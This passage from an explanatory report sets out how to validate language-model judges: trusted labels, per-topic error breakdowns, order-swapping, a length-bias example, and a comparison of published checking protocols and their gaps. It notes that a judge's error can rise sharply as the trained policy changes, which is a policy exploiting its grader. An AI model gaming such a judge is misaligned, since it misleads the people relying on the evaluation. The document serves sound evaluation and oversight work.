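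2. Obtain trusted labels. Use a program where one can settle the answer, and otherwise have several qualified people rate each pair. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because GPT-4's explanations persuaded some MT-Bench raters to change their votes.
3. Measure the judge's error by topic and by response feature, such as length, formatting, confident tone and the presence of an apology. Four hundred pairs measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 4 points, but a topic with only 40 pairs has a margin of about 12 points and needs more.
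4. Run every pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Count unreadable verdicts separately. In Yang and colleagues' debates, the software recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for response A.
5. Repeat the test with new pairs after each round of training.

The third step is the most informative. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs where the better response is longer and 60% of pairs where it is shorter. If the better response is longer in two thirds of the pairs, the judge's overall accuracy is 80%, which looks acceptable, but the breakdown shows a length bias. The team should then correct for length or change the judge.

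Norman and colleagues propose five steps for checking a judge: correct agreement for chance, swap the order of the responses, run the judge at least three times, use at least two benchmarks of different kinds, and check that a highly repeatable judge doesn't have a position bias above 0.10. These steps require few resources and would catch many bad judges. But the limit on position bias is generous. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a bias of 0.094, even though it chose the response in one position about 59% of the time. The tests of repeatability and position bias also don't catch a preference for longer responses.

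Yang and colleagues add a test with harmless padding. They also ask researchers to report unreadable verdicts and, for panels of judges, how correlated their errors are. Dev and colleagues provide software that edits responses to test whether a judge's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. People still have to check the edits. When the software tried to add violations to 16 records of AI agents at work, people had to revise 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged only 11 of the 16 correctly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical way to justify replacing human annotators with a model.

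The protocols from Norman, Yang and Dev and their colleagues are meant for checking judges used for evaluation, so they don't include a new test after each round of training. Judges used for training need that test, because their error rates can rise sharply as the policy changes, as happened in Wang's maths experiments. At about a dollar per human preference, three ratings for each of 400 pairs would cost about $1,200 a round, though expert labels would cost much more.
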